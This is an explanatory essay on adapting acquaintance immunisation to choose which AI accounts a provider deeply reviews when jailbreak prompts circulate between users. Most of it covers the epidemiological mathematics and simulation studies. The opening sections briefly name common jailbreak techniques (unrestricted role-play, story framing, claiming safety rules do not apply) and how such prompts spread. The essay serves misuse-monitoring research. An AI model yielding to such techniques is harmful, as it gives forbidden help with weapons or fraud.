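# Acquaintance immunisation and the choice of which AI accounts to monitor for misuse

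## Choosing which accounts to review when jailbreaks are shared

Companies that offer AI models to the public forbid some uses, such as getting help with weapons or fraud, and monitor users' accounts for breaches. Some users work out how to get the forbidden help and then teach others. A large provider has many millions of accounts and can look closely at only a tiny share of them, so it has to choose which ones to review.

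Epidemiologists face a similar problem when vaccine is scarce and nobody knows who meets whom. One solution is acquaintance immunisation, which involves picking people at random, asking each to name a contact, and vaccinating the contacts rather than the people who named them. This tends to reach sociable people, because more people could name them as a contact, and they are also the people who would pass a disease to the most others. The idea might appeal to an AI provider, but it is less clear whether it would work.

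### Screening everyone, reviewing a few

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a way of prompting, that gets an AI model to give help its provider has forbidden. Many techniques require no programming, only words. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) lists several recurring ones: telling the model to play a character without restrictions, putting the request inside a story, and claiming that the usual safety rules do not apply. A prompt that works is text, so its author can paste it into a chat group for others to copy. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of jailbreak prompts in circulation, found that they generally appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached other platforms later.

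An account is a login to the service, and it does not always correspond to one person. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a footnote in an earlier OpenAI study, according to which someone with several accounts may be counted several times. Multiple accounts are a nuisance for advertisers but a bigger problem for anyone trying to stop misuse by closing accounts, since the person behind a closed account may already have another.

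Providers monitor accounts through automatic screening and deep review. Automatic screening uses small programs that need little compute to score all messages for signs of misuse. In deep review, a person or a model that needs much more compute closely examines one account's activity. The reviewer might read weeks of conversation to judge whether questions about toxins come from a pharmacology student or someone planning a poisoning. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes a similar arrangement, in which automated systems look for violations and staff may then review what those systems flag. The review budget is the fixed number of accounts a provider can deeply review in a given period.

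The budget limits deep review and hardly touches screening. Scoring a message usually adds a little to the cost of generating the reply, so screening can grow along with the business that pays for it, and no account has to go without. A reviewer's day does not stretch like that. Suppose a provider employs 100 reviewers, each of whom gets through 16 accounts a day at half an hour apiece and works 250 days a year. Together they review 400,000 accounts a year, or about one for every 3,000 of OpenAI's weekly users. (The staffing figures are invented, to give a sense of scale; OpenAI's moderation page gives none.)

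Models can do some of this work, which loosens the limit but doesn't remove it. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes models that summarise users' appeals so that human reviewers can focus on the hard cases. But a strong model reading a month of someone's conversations uses far more computing power than a small one scoring a single message, and people are reluctant to leave the most serious decisions to software. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a hypothetical AI developer has a human review the worst incidents before anyone reports a user to the authorities.

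*Auditing the Judge* (2026) examines a similar problem, checking a model's answers on a fixed review budget when human attention and computing are scarce. It notes that a common summary score for ranking methods averages over every possible budget, giving a budget of 80% as much weight as one of 5%, although any real system operates at a single budget. This matters for choosing accounts too. The hypothetical staff above could review about 0.03% of accounts in a year, and a selection rule that works very well when it covers a fifth of the population may be worth very little at that level. Vaccination campaigns normally treat a far larger share of people than any provider could review.

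The most suspicious account is not always the one most worth reviewing. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the priority for reviewing an answer should depend on how likely the answer is to be wrong, whether a review can change anything, how much is at stake and what resources the review takes. Something similar must hold for accounts. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of chatbot users, found that many people who jailbreak do it to explore boundaries, to entertain themselves or to get information the chatbot has refused them. One respondent was writing a book with a gory scene. Quick screening may well correctly flag such a person, but a deep review of the account would achieve almost nothing. A user who supplies dozens of others with working prompts might matter much more, even if their account looks no more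 suspicious in screening.

### Ties, degree and hubs

Those two users differ in whom they know, and network science has a few terms for describing this. A sharing tie links two accounts whose users pass prompts to each other. An account's degree is its number of ties, following the general definition for networks in *Friendship paradoxes in networks* (Lee and Jo, 2026). A hub is an account with far more ties than most.

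In an example group of six people, Ana swaps prompts with Ben, Chloe, Dev and Ema, and Ema also swaps prompts with Farid. There are no other ties. Ana's degree is four, Ema's is two, and everyone else's is one, so Ana is the closest thing to a hub in a group this small.

Now give the provider time to review one account. If it chooses uniformly at random (the random rule), it lands on Ana one time in six, or about 17%. If it always takes the account with the most ties (the highest-degree rule), it gets Ana every time, but it has to know all five ties before it can begin. The acquaintance rule chooses an account at random and then acts on a randomly chosen contact of that account. Starting from Ben, Chloe or Dev, it reaches Ana for certain, since they have no other contact. Starting from Ema it reaches Ana half the time, and starting from Farid or from Ana herself it goes elsewhere. The chance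 of reviewing Ana is therefore

(1 + 1 + 1 + ½) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.58,

three and a half times what the random rule gives. The provider looked up the contacts of a single account to get there.

*Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review of the field, observes that targeted vaccination is so effective because it uses detailed information about the network, but that this also makes it hardly feasible, since real networks are only partly known. It presents the acquaintance rule, which doesn't require a map of the whole network, as a way around this difficulty. An AI provider seems to be in the same position or a worse one, because users trade prompts in forums and private chats that belong to other companies, and the provider sees only what people type into its own model.

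Health workers can also apply the acquaintance rule before anybody is ill, because it doesn't require knowing who infected whom. Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham point out this advantage in *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, which proposed the rule. Tracing follows a chain of infection backwards, so it can't start until there is an outbreak. A provider using the acquaintance rule could, in principle, have its reviewers watching the right accounts before the next jailbreak exists.

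### What a review is supposed to achieve

Which accounts are the right ones to review depends on what the provider wants from the review, and it may want several different things. Suppose Farid writes a new jailbreak and sends it to Ema. Ema sends it to Ana, who passes it to her three other contacts. Dev then uses it to get help with a fraud.

The provider may only want to stop misuse by the account it is watching, which is the aim of most ordinary enforcement. In *An Example Safety Case*, for instance, the developer temporarily suspends an account that makes repeated suspicious requests. If the requests continue, it warns the user and then bans the account. A provider with this aim needs to watch Dev, and the pattern of ties is little help in finding him. Ana is the best-connected person in the group, but she may never ask the model for anything harmful.

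The provider may instead want to discover the new jailbreak early. It then matters little whose account reveals the prompt, or whether that person did any harm with it. Once the provider has seen the prompt, it can write a patch, a change to the model or its filters that stops a known jailbreak for every account. Ana is a good person to watch, since most of what circulates in the group eventually reaches her. Farid would be better still if the provider could know in advance that he would write the jailbreak. The provider can also find jailbreaks without watching accounts. The developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls below what a novice might conceivably spend.

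The remaining aim is to stop the jailbreak from spreading to other people. Removing Ana from the chain before she passes the prompt on keeps it from reaching Ben, Chloe and Dev, while removing Ben doesn't stop anyone else from receiving it. Position in the network therefore matters a great deal here, and Cohen and his co-authors designed their rule to stop this kind of spread.

Vaccination does only this last job, and it also protects the person treated, which no account review does. It does not alert doctors to a new strain, and the people vaccinated were not doing anything that needed to be stopped. Someone vaccinated unnecessarily still becomes immune, whereas an account holder reviewed unnecessarily has a stranger read their conversations and may have to appeal a suspension. An unnecessary review can therefore wrong somebody, and the acquaintance rule by design selects people because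 of whom they know, with no evidence about what they have done.

Reviewing accounts is also a rather poor way to reduce the sharing of jailbreaks. In the idealised models, a vaccinated person can neither catch the disease nor pass it on. If the provider suspends Ana, she can no longer test prompts on its model from that account, which may dampen her enthusiasm. But she can still use her chat group to forward Farid's text to Dev without opening the model, and the provider cannot stop her.

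Evidence from public health should therefore be applied only to the aim it bears on. Lee and Jo describe two relevant kinds of study. In one, researchers monitor people's named contacts as sensors, hoping to notice an outbreak sooner, and do not intervene in the spread. In the other, they immunise the contacts, usually in a simulation, and measure how much smaller the epidemic becomes. Success with sensors would encourage a provider that wants to discover jailbreaks early, but it would not show whether suspending well-connected users slows the trade in prompts. Neither kind of result would help much in finding Dev.

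### An untested analogy

Applying the acquaintance rule to AI accounts is an analogy for now. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of the rule on such accounts, and no provider appears to have said that it selects accounts this way. Lee and Jo sort the practical uses of the underlying network effect into four groups (detecting and mitigating outbreaks, spreading information, sampling and polling, and explaining biased perceptions), and monitoring accounts for misuse is not among them.

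A few works come close to applying the acquaintance rule to account monitoring. Cohen and colleagues end their paper by suggesting that their approach may be relevant to other networks, including terrorist ones, which they think could be broken up efficiently by concentrating on people named by another member. They give no data on such networks, but the remark shows that they were already considering uses beyond disease. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, model how errors in AI-generated content pass from person to person and then return to the AI systems through retraining. They conclude that regulation should target the most central points in the information network. However, they study distorted information rather than jailbreaks, and finding the most central points requires a map of the network, which the acquaintance rule does not need. OpenAI's *disrupting malicious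 uses of ai* reports that the company banned a network of accounts that posed as a dating agency to target young men in Indonesia. Those accounts all belonged to one scam, whereas the acquaintance rule would mostly find people with nothing in common except a habit of swapping prompts.

Asking someone to name a contact is the step of acquaintance immunisation that fits AI accounts worst. A nurse can ask a patient to name a friend, but a provider can hardly ask a random customer who they trade jailbreaks with. The provider would have to infer the tie from traces, such as the same peculiar wording in two accounts within a few days. If a computer can run that search for one account, it can perhaps run it for all of them, which would give the provider a rough map of the contacts and let it use the highest-degree rule after all. The acquaintance rule keeps its advantage only where it is practical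 to look up one account's contacts but not everybody's. That could well be the case if each lookup needs a person's judgement, or if privacy rules forbid searching everyone's conversations for matches.

Starting from random accounts is also a problem because most customers of a real provider, unlike the six people in the example, have presumably never exchanged a jailbreak with anyone and have no contact to name. If one account in a thousand has a sharing tie, a provider must draw about a thousand accounts to find one. The provider could instead start from accounts that automatic screening has already flagged and review their contacts. That may be sensible, but it is closer to contact tracing than to the rule Cohen and his co-authors analysed, and their results do not automatically apply to it.

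## The 2003 model of vaccinating acquaintances

Cohen and two fellow physicists published the acquaintance rule in 2003. Random vaccination works badly on a network with hubs. Vaccinating the hubs works better, and the physicists wanted to know how much of that benefit a health service could get without mapping the network.

### Why random vaccination fails where there are hubs

A disease's reproduction number, R, is the average number of new cases that each case causes. An outbreak can grow when R is above 1 and dies out when R is below 1. If a random fraction v of the population has had a vaccine that always works, R falls to (1 − v) times its old value, because a fraction v of the people each case would have infected are now immune. A disease with an R of 4 therefore dies out once more than three quarters of people are immune. Cohen and colleagues note that many diseases require 80% to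 100% of people to be immunised, and give 95% for measles.

Hubs make things worse because they are more likely both to catch the disease and to pass it on. Someone with 40 ties has about 20 times as many chances to catch it as someone with two, and then has far more people to infect. A person's contribution to the spread therefore grows roughly with the square of their number of ties, and a few very sociable people can keep R high while almost everyone else contributes little. Random vaccination is no more likely to reach those few than anyone else.

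The extreme case is a network whose degrees follow a power law, meaning that the share of people with k ties is proportional to k raised to a fixed negative power, the size of which is called the degree exponent. With an exponent of 2.5, people with ten times as many ties are about 300 times rarer, but still too common to ignore. When the exponent is 3 or less, the average of the squared degrees rises without limit as the network and its largest hubs grow. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani showed in *Immunization of complex networks* that the fraction a random campaign must vaccinate then approaches 100%.

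They also simulated an infection that people can catch again after recovering. On a network where everyone had a similar number of ties, random vaccination eliminated the infection once about 38% of people were immune. On a power-law network, random vaccination worked only if everyone was vaccinated, but vaccinating the best-connected people first eliminated the infection once about 16% of people were immune.

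That second campaign follows the highest-degree rule. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a person's degree is well defined, because what counts as a social relation is a matter of judgement.

### Why contacts have more ties

The acquaintance rule relies on the fact that people's friends have, on average, more friends than they do. Feld (1991) explained this in *Why Your Friends Have More Friends Than You Do*, using an earlier survey of friendships in 12 high schools. At one of them, Marketville, 146 girls had at least one friend who also named them as a friend. These girls had 2.7 friends each on average, but their friends had 3.4. Eighty of the girls had fewer friends than their own friends did on average, and only 41 had more.

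A girl with six friends appears on six other girls' lists and a girl with one friend appears on only one, so anyone who reads the lists sees the popular girls' names more often. The effect has little to do with the girls being teenagers. It is called the friendship paradox, a name Lee and Jo trace to a 1999 paper.

The size of the effect takes only a few lines to work out. Let P(k) be the share of people who have k ties, and let m be the mean degree. Now pick a tie at random, then pick one of its two ends. A person with k ties holds k of all the tie-ends in the network, so the chance of landing on somebody with degree k is

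φ(k) = k P(k) ÷ m.

Dividing by m simply makes the chances add up to 1. To get the expected degree of the person at the end of the tie, multiply each k by φ(k) and add up. This gives the average of k² divided by m. The variance of the degrees is the average of k² minus m², so

expected degree at the end of a random tie = m + variance ÷ m.

The right-hand side equals m only if everybody has the same number of ties. Otherwise it is larger, and it can be many times larger if the number of ties varies a lot from person to person.

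The same quantity determines how fast a disease spreads. Suppose an infected person passes the disease along any given tie with probability q. Early in an outbreak, a newly infected person is somebody at the end of a tie, with m + variance ÷ m ties on average. One of those leads back to whoever infected them, so

R = q × (m + variance ÷ m − 1),

a formula that Britton, Janson and Martin-Löf (2007), in *Graphs with specified degree distributions, simple epidemics and local vaccination strategies*, derive for large random networks. The variation in degree that makes hubs dangerous is thus also what makes them easy to find by asking for a contact. It is a lucky coincidence for anyone with a shortage of vaccine.

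### A random tie is not a random person's contact

Someone applying the acquaintance rule picks a person at random and then one of that person's contacts, which can give a different result from picking a tie at random.

The earlier group of six, with Ana at its centre, shows the difference between picking a random end of a random tie and picking a random contact of a random person. The group has five ties and so ten tie-ends, four of which are Ana's. The first method therefore picks Ana 40% of the time, while the second picks her 58% of the time. The second figure is higher because Ben, Chloe and Dev can name only Ana, and each of them is as likely as she is to be the starting person, although she has four times as many ties. The expected degree of the person picked is 2.4 with the first method and about 2.96 with the second.

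Feld knew this and drew four networks to illustrate it. Each network has four people with three friends and twelve people with one friend, so the mean degree is 1.5 and the expected degree at the end of a random tie is 2.0, regardless of who is friends with whom. But the expected degree of a random person's contact does depend on who is friends with whom. If the four people with three friends are friends only with one another, it is 1.5, so asking for a contact is no better than picking a person at random. If each of the four is instead the only friend of three of the others, it rises to 2.5.

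Thirty years later, *Interventions with Inversity in Unknown Networks Can Help Regulate Contagion* (Kumar, Krackhardt and Feld, 2021) gave the general condition. It depends on inversity, the correlation across all ties between the degree at one end and 1 divided by the degree at the other. When inversity is positive, hubs tend to be tied to people with few ties, and a random person's contact has a higher expected degree than the person at the end of a random tie. When it is negative, the person at the end of a random tie has the higher expected degree. The two averages are equal when inversity is zero, as it is when the degrees at the two ends of a tie are independent.

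It is hard to predict which starting point a real network will favour. Among the networks Lee and Jo measured, Twitter favoured starting from a person the most and Flickr the least, though both are online social networks. They report that in either case the acquaintance rule picks people with at least as many ties, on average, as the random rule does, though it may gain nothing.

Cohen and colleagues assume that degrees at the two ends of a tie are unrelated, which lets them use φ(k) for both procedures.

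### Counting the people nobody names

Finding hubs more often than chance doesn't determine how many people a campaign has to vaccinate. To calculate that number, Cohen and colleagues follow the disease along a chain of ties and work out how often it reaches someone who is immune.

Suppose health workers keep applying the rule until they have asked for a contact c times per head of population. (They may draw the same person twice, so c can exceed 1.) Ana, who has four contacts, is one of N people. On any one draw the workers pick her with probability 1/N, and she then names Ben with probability 1/4. The chance that she fails to name Ben on that draw is 1 − 1/(4N), and the chance that she fails to name him on all cN draws is very nearly e^(−c/4). For a contact with k ties it is

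e^(−c/k).

Because people name an acquaintance at random, those with more ties are less likely to name any particular one. If workers ask an average of once per person, a contact with two ties has a 61% chance of never naming you, and a contact with 40 ties has a 97.5% chance.

Most people have contacts of several kinds, so the next step is to average over them. The chance that a contact of unknown degree does not name you is

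ν = sum over k of φ(k) × e^(−c/k).

A person with k contacts stays unvaccinated only if none of them names her. If each contact fails to name her with probability ν, this happens with probability ν^k, so hubs are more likely to be vaccinated. When ν is 0.98, a person with two contacts has a 96% chance of staying unvaccinated, compared with 45% for a person with 40.

Now picture the disease reaching Ana from Ema and moving on to Ben, and let Ana have k ties in all. Two things must be true of her for the chain to hold. None of the k − 2 contacts who are off the chain can have named her, which has probability ν^(k−2). And she cannot have named Ema or Ben, because then one of them would be immune and the chain would break there. That has probability e^(−c/k) for each of them, or e^(−2c/k) for both. (Ema and Ben might also have named Ana, but the calculation deals with that when it reaches their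 own places in the chain.)

Someone like Ana has k − 1 ties along which to pass the disease on, and it reaches people of degree k with probability φ(k). Putting these together gives the average number of onward steps. If the disease crosses every tie it meets, the outbreak is on the edge of dying out when

sum over k of φ(k) × (k − 1) × ν^(k−2) × e^(−2c/k) = 1.

Real infections often fail to cross. The chance q that a disease passes along a tie depends on how infectious it is and how long the illness lasts, and including it just multiplies the sum:

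R = q × sum over k of φ(k) × (k − 1) × ν^(k−2) × e^(−2c/k).

When c is zero, nobody is immune, ν is 1, and the formula reduces to the earlier one for R. As c rises, the terms for large k shrink fastest.

It remains to turn askings into vaccinations. Since a person with k ties escapes with probability ν^k, the fraction vaccinated is

f = 1 − sum over k of P(k) × ν^k.

Raising c until R reaches 1 and then calculating f gives the threshold. The original argument was a physicist's derivation and not quite a proof, but Britton and colleagues gave formal proofs and obtained the same expression for R.

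### What the equations predict

For power-law networks with exponents between 2 and 3, Cohen and colleagues found that the acquaintance rule has a vaccination threshold of about 25% of the population, while random vaccination has to cover nearly everyone. These figures assume the worst case, a disease that crosses every tie. Simulations on networks of a million people matched the equations. For less infectious diseases, the acquaintance rule reduced the threshold by a similar proportion or more.

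A variant of the 2003 model vaccinates only people whom at least two others have named. A person with few ties might be named once by chance but is unlikely to be named twice, so fewer doses go to such people and the threshold falls further. However, this variant requires more requests for names.

Even the ordinary version requires health workers to ask for names many times. According to a footnote, reaching the threshold takes about 0.81 requests per head of population for an exponent of 2.5, 0.52 for an exponent of 3 and 0.28 for an exponent of 3.5. With an exponent of 2.5, health workers would make about four requests for every five people in the country. Getting more than one name from each person would cut the figures to roughly 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, according to the same footnote. It also describes asking as cheap, which is true compared with making and giving a vaccine.

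The contrast between 25% and nearly 100% depends on networks having power-law exponents between 2 and 3. Cohen and colleagues believed that most known networks do, but this has since been disputed. Broido and Clauset (2018), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, fitted power laws to 927 sets of network data from many sciences and compared them with other heavy-tailed curves. Only 4% showed the strongest kind of evidence for a power law, and social networks were at best weak examples. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, replied in effect that this test required unrealistically clean data. They found that scale-free networks are much less rare if the definition allows departures from an exact power law that keep the same kind of tail.

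The acquaintance rule's advantage doesn't depend on which side is right. It comes from the variance of the degrees, which can be high even if they don't follow any particular curve. Cohen and colleagues also tested the rule on populations with a large group that had few ties and a small group that had many, and it did much better than random choice there too. It even helped when degrees clustered around a single value.

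The gain is modest in that last case, though. Britton and colleagues consider a network with an average of six ties per person, random variation around that figure and no real hubs, on which a disease starts with an R of 3. The random rule requires vaccinating two thirds of the population. Solving the equations above for the same network gives about 56% for the acquaintance rule, too small an improvement to justify redesigning a vaccination campaign. They also tested a rule that picks ties at random and vaccinates one end of each. It did about as well as the acquaintance rule, which was slightly better when vaccine was scarce and slightly worse when there was more of it.

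### A population of 10,000

A small invented population makes the equations easier to follow. Suppose there are 10,000 people, of whom 9,500 have 2 ties and 500 have 40, and that a disease passes along each tie with probability 0.1. (The arithmetic would be the same for 10,000 accounts joined by sharing ties.)

The 9,500 people hold 19,000 tie-ends and the 500 hubs hold 20,000, which makes 39,000 altogether and a mean degree of 3.9. Although hubs are only 5% of the population, they sit at 20,000 ÷ 39,000, or about 51%, of the tie-ends. The expected degree at the end of a random tie is

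(0.487 × 2) + (0.513 × 40) ≈ 21.5.

The variance formula gives the same answer. The average squared degree is 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 1,600 = 83.8, so the variance is 83.8 − 3.9² ≈ 68.6, and 3.9 + 68.6 ÷ 3.9 ≈ 21.5. With one tie leading back to the source of infection,

R = 0.1 × (21.49 − 1) ≈ 2.05.

Left alone, then, the disease can take off.

Under the random rule, R falls to 1 when the unvaccinated share is 1 ÷ 2.05, or about 48.8%. The health service has to vaccinate the other 51.2%, roughly 5,120 people.

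The highest-degree rule starts with the hubs. Before vaccination they supply 0.513 × 39 = 20 of the onward ties in the formula for R, and everybody else supplies only 0.487 × 1. Since q is 0.1, the total has to come down to 10. If a share s of the hubs remains unvaccinated,

20s + 0.487 = 10,

which gives s ≈ 0.476. The service vaccinates the remaining 52.4% of the hubs, about 262 people, and nobody else.

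For the acquaintance rule, the condition that R equals 1 becomes

0.487 × e^(−c) + 20 × ν^38 × e^(−c/20) = 10, where ν = 0.487 × e^(−c/2) + 0.513 × e^(−c/40).

This equation has no neat solution, but it can be solved by trying values of c. The left side is about 10.58 at c = 0.07 and 9.92 at c = 0.077, and it equals 10 at c ≈ 0.0761, or about 761 askings. There, ν is about 0.981, so a person with two ties has a 3.8% chance of being vaccinated (1 − ν² ≈ 0.038) and a hub has a 53.9% chance (1 − ν^40 ≈ 0.539). That comes to 361 ordinary people and 269 hubs, or 630 in all.

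| Rule | Hubs vaccinated | Others vaccinated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 256 | 4,863 | 5,119 |
| Acquaintance | 269 | 361 | 630 |
| Highest-degree | 262 | 0 | 262 |

All three rules vaccinate about half of the hubs, because stopping this disease requires it. They differ in how many other people they vaccinate. The random rule vaccinates nearly 5,000 people with two ties, who hardly affect the outbreak. The acquaintance rule vaccinates only 361 such people, but they still receive more than half of its doses.

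The acquaintance rule also has to immunise a few more hubs than the highest-degree rule does, even with 361 other people immune. A hub asked for a name has 40 contacts to choose from, so it is unlikely to name any particular one. A hub surrounded by other hubs is therefore a little more likely to be missed, and this disease mostly travels along ties between hubs.

Vaccinating only people who have been named twice would remove most of the waste. A rough calculation for the same population puts the threshold at around 330 vaccinations, not far above the 262 of the highest-degree rule, but the number of requests for a name rises from about 760 to about 1,800. In *Improving immunization strategies*, Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues get close to the highest-degree rule by asking each person for a contact who has more ties than the person does, or more than some set number. This method also needs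 no map of the network, but people have to know roughly how many ties their contacts have.

### What the model takes for granted

The 630 depends on several simplifications, and some of them matter more than others.

The most important assumption is probably that the degrees at the two ends of a tie are unrelated. If the 500 hubs among the same 10,000 people knew only one another, a random person would be a hub 5% of the time and would name a hub 5% of the time, so the acquaintance rule would pick hubs no more often than the random rule. Real networks are rarely so segregated. Cohen and colleagues tested a milder version by rejecting many of the ties between people of unequal degree as they built their networks (about two thirds of those between somebody with 2 ties and somebody with 40), and the rule still did far better than random choice. But it would be a poor choice for a community of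 experts who swap things mainly among themselves.

The model also assumes that the vaccine always works, so the calculation can delete vaccinated people from the network. *Statistical physics of vaccination* (Wang, Bauch and colleagues, 2016) reports that licensed vaccines fail to produce immunity in an estimated 2% to 50% of recipients, even under ideal conditions. In the invented population, a vaccine that failed half the time would leave R at about 1.05 even if the health service vaccinated every hub. An AI provider has more reason to worry about this than a health service does, because suspensions are easy to get round.

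Vaccine failures also complicate the mathematics. A vaccinated person who can still catch the disease may pass it on, and the fact that somebody named her gives information about her contacts. In *Evaluation of vaccination strategies for SIR epidemics on random networks incorporating household structure*, Ball and Sirl (2016) handle imperfect vaccines with a more elaborate model that also includes infection within households. In this model, acquaintance vaccination could still do significantly better than the best plan based on household size, provided that some people had very many ties outside the home.

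The derivation also assumes that chains of contacts never loop back on themselves, whereas in life two of your friends are quite likely to be friends with each other, as in a household. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* explains that results of this type are exact on networks without loops and remain good on large random ones, where loops are long, but that short loops can make them inaccurate. The model keeps ties fixed, so nobody makes a new friend between when people are asked to name acquaintances and the outbreak.

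Health workers can also ask the same person more than once. *Epidemics and vaccination on weighted graphs* (2011) examines a version in which they ask each person at most once. Because several people may name the same contact, the workers vaccinate fewer people than they ask, and in many cases R stays above 1 even after they have asked everybody. In the invented population, they ask only 761 times among 10,000 people, which is far from asking everybody, but a more infectious disease could bring them close to that limit.

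Finally, everyone asked must name a real contact, chosen at random from their contacts. Cohen and colleagues did give this requirement some thought.

### Lying, privacy and suspects

If health workers gave priority to people who claimed the most contacts, anyone who wanted a dose could exaggerate. Cohen and colleagues expected less cheating under the acquaintance rule because people report on others rather than themselves. They also thought people would have a good reason to be honest, since vaccinating their real contacts would reduce their own risk of infection.

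They also suggested that health workers leave a small proportion of the named contacts unvaccinated and vaccinate a few people picked directly at random. This reduces efficiency only slightly and makes the system harder to manipulate, because naming somebody no longer guarantees them a dose. It also protects privacy, since a neighbour who sees you getting the vaccine can't be sure that anybody named you.

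Both arguments depend on vaccination being good for the person who receives it. This matters because the paper closes with a remark about terrorist networks, an early suggestion that the method could be used on suspects. Scientific American's news report on the paper, *'Six Degrees of Immunization' Strategy Proposed*, quoted the remark in full and also mentioned the more obvious use in poor countries short of vaccine.

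Yet a member of such a network has a strong reason to lie, because naming his friends, and perhaps his protectors, gets them arrested or killed. He might instead name a rival, a stranger, or somebody who has already fled. The derivation assumes that he picks at random among his true contacts. If he doesn't, φ(k) no longer describes the people he names, and the friendship paradox no longer implies that they tend to be well connected.

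The added randomness becomes much harder to defend too. Vaccinating a few unnamed people who didn't strictly need it does them a small favour, but removing a few unnamed people from society to protect informants would be monstrous, and the paper does not suggest it. Reviewing an AI account falls between the two. A random review might be tolerable if the reviewer only looks at the account, but much less so if the review tends to lead to a suspension.

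## Simulated vaccination on measured contact networks

The 25% threshold of 2003 came from networks that a computer generated from a formula. Other researchers have since simulated vaccination on real contacts recorded in diaries, surveys and phones. The acquaintance rule nearly always did better than random choice, but the size of the gain varied widely with how many people the campaign could reach, who knew whom, and what it took to find that out.

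### French contact diaries

*Halting SARS-CoV-2 by Targeting High-Contact Individuals* (Manzo and van de Rijt, 2020) used a 2012 survey in which 2,033 people in France kept a diary of everyone they spoke to at close range over two days. The median was 8 contacts a day and the mean about 9.5. People with many contacts spent roughly as long with each one as other people did, so each contact was no less risky.

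The two sociologists then built a network of 2,029 simulated people, gave each the number of ties that one respondent had reported, and connected them at random. Every day they picked a fixed number of people and removed them from the epidemic, whether or not they were already infected. Without any intervention, about 437 people were ill at the peak. The table gives the peak under each rule (all figures are medians of 100 runs).

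| People picked per day | Random rule | Acquaintance rule | Highest-degree rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 394 | 382.5 | 298.5 |
| 3 | 341.5 | 262.5 | 131.5 |
| 5 | 295 | 184 | 52.5 |
| 10 | 174 | 62 | 16 |

Vaccinating ten people a day reduced the peak to 40% of its original height under the random rule, 14% under the acquaintance rule and 4% under the highest-degree rule. Vaccinating five people a day by the acquaintance rule worked about as well as vaccinating ten at random.

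The top row is the most relevant to an AI provider, which can review only a tiny share of its accounts. At one vaccination a day, the campaign had reached only 54 people, under 3% of the population, by the day the unchecked epidemic peaked. The peak was just 3% lower under the acquaintance rule than under the random rule, a gap far smaller than the variation between runs, and 24% lower under the highest-degree rule. A map of the network is especially valuable when the budget is small, because it lets the campaign vaccinate the biggest hubs first, whereas a handful of random contacts may not include any.

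These simulations may understate the rule's benefit because real hubs are probably bigger than the simulated ones. The diaries had room for only 40 contacts, and the main simulations leave out the extra contacts of 257 people with very sociable jobs, who reported 58 more a day on average. The simulations may also overstate the benefit, because the diaries don't record whom the contacts know and Manzo and van de Rijt had to invent the ties. They joined people at random, which assumes, as Cohen and colleagues did, that the degrees at the two ends of a tie are unrelated. They also varied how often two contacts of the same person knew each other, and the three rules kept the same order.

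### Indian villages

*Efficient vaccination strategies for epidemic control using network information* (Yang, McKhann and colleagues, 2019) simulated vaccination on real social networks from a survey of 75 villages in Karnataka, in southern India. The survey asked people about 12 kinds of relationship, such as who visited their home and whom they would borrow money from. Each simulation vaccinated 10% of a village and then introduced a disease. On average, 41.0% of villagers caught the disease without vaccination, 27.7% under the random rule, 23.3% under the acquaintance rule and 9.4% under the highest-degree rule.

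The acquaintance rule therefore prevented infections in another 4.4% of the population compared with the random rule. This was 16% of the infections that occurred under the random rule, or 10.7% of those that occurred with no vaccination. The paper's discussion gives the figure as 11% and mistakenly describes it as relative to random vaccination, while the abstract correctly gives it as one-sixth. The gain was modest, only about a quarter of the improvement that the highest-degree rule made over random choice, compared with about 70% in the French simulations at ten people a day.

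A likely reason for this is that well-connected villagers tended to know one another. The size of the hubs can't explain it, since the number of ties varied about as much in the villages as in the French diaries. Lee and Jo's formula shows why ties between hubs matter. A person's chance of being named is proportional to the sum, over their contacts, of 1 divided by each contact's number of ties. A villager with 20 contacts who have 20 ties each scores 20 × 1/20 = 1. A villager with two contacts who have two ties each also scores 1, so the acquaintance rule is no more likely to find the first than the second. The simulated diseases also differed. In the villages, an infected person could infect at most one other per time step, which limits how much a hub can spread the disease.

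Kumar and colleagues propose a way round the problem that still needs no map of the network. Instead of asking each person for one contact, health workers ask them to name each of their contacts with the same fixed probability, perhaps by rolling a die for each one and naming those who get a six. The villager with 20 contacts then has 20 chances of being named, each equally likely to succeed however many ties those contacts have.

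Both methods were tested on the same Indian villages. The die-rolling method did better when the network joined individuals, but the ordinary acquaintance rule did better when it joined households, although both networks came from the same survey. An AI provider would similarly have to choose whether to treat one person's several accounts as one point in the network or several, and that choice could change which method it should use.

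In the household networks, immunising about 25% of households by either method gave as much protection as immunising about 50% at random. Protection was measured by how infectious a disease could be, relative to how fast people recover, before an outbreak took off. This halving of the doses needed for a given level of protection isn't directly comparable to the prevention of one infection in six, which was measured with the number of doses fixed.

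Yang and colleagues also found that a very crude map of contacts works much better than none. They simulated asking everyone in a village to name up to three contacts, drawing a map from the answers and vaccinating the 10% of people with the most ties on it. Only 9.8% of villagers then caught the disease, almost as few as with the complete map. When each villager named just one contact, 15.6% caught it, compared with 23.3% under the acquaintance rule. Unlike that rule, the mapping method requires health workers to interview the whole village, which lets them compare the answers.

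A simpler alternative did slightly better than the acquaintance rule for about the same number of interviews. Health workers stopped people at random, asked how many contacts they had and vaccinated only those with at least a typical number, which left 21.2% infected. This method relies on people answering honestly about themselves, which Cohen and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

### When people are missing from the map

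Everyone in those simulated villages could be interviewed. In *Immunization Strategies in Networks with Missing Data*, Rosenblatt, Smith and colleagues (2020) considered populations in which many people cannot be. They generated networks of 1,000 people resembling one recorded in Colorado Springs among people at high risk of HIV, including sex workers and people who inject drugs. They hid a random share of the people, chose whom to immunise from the rest, and ran the epidemic on the full network.

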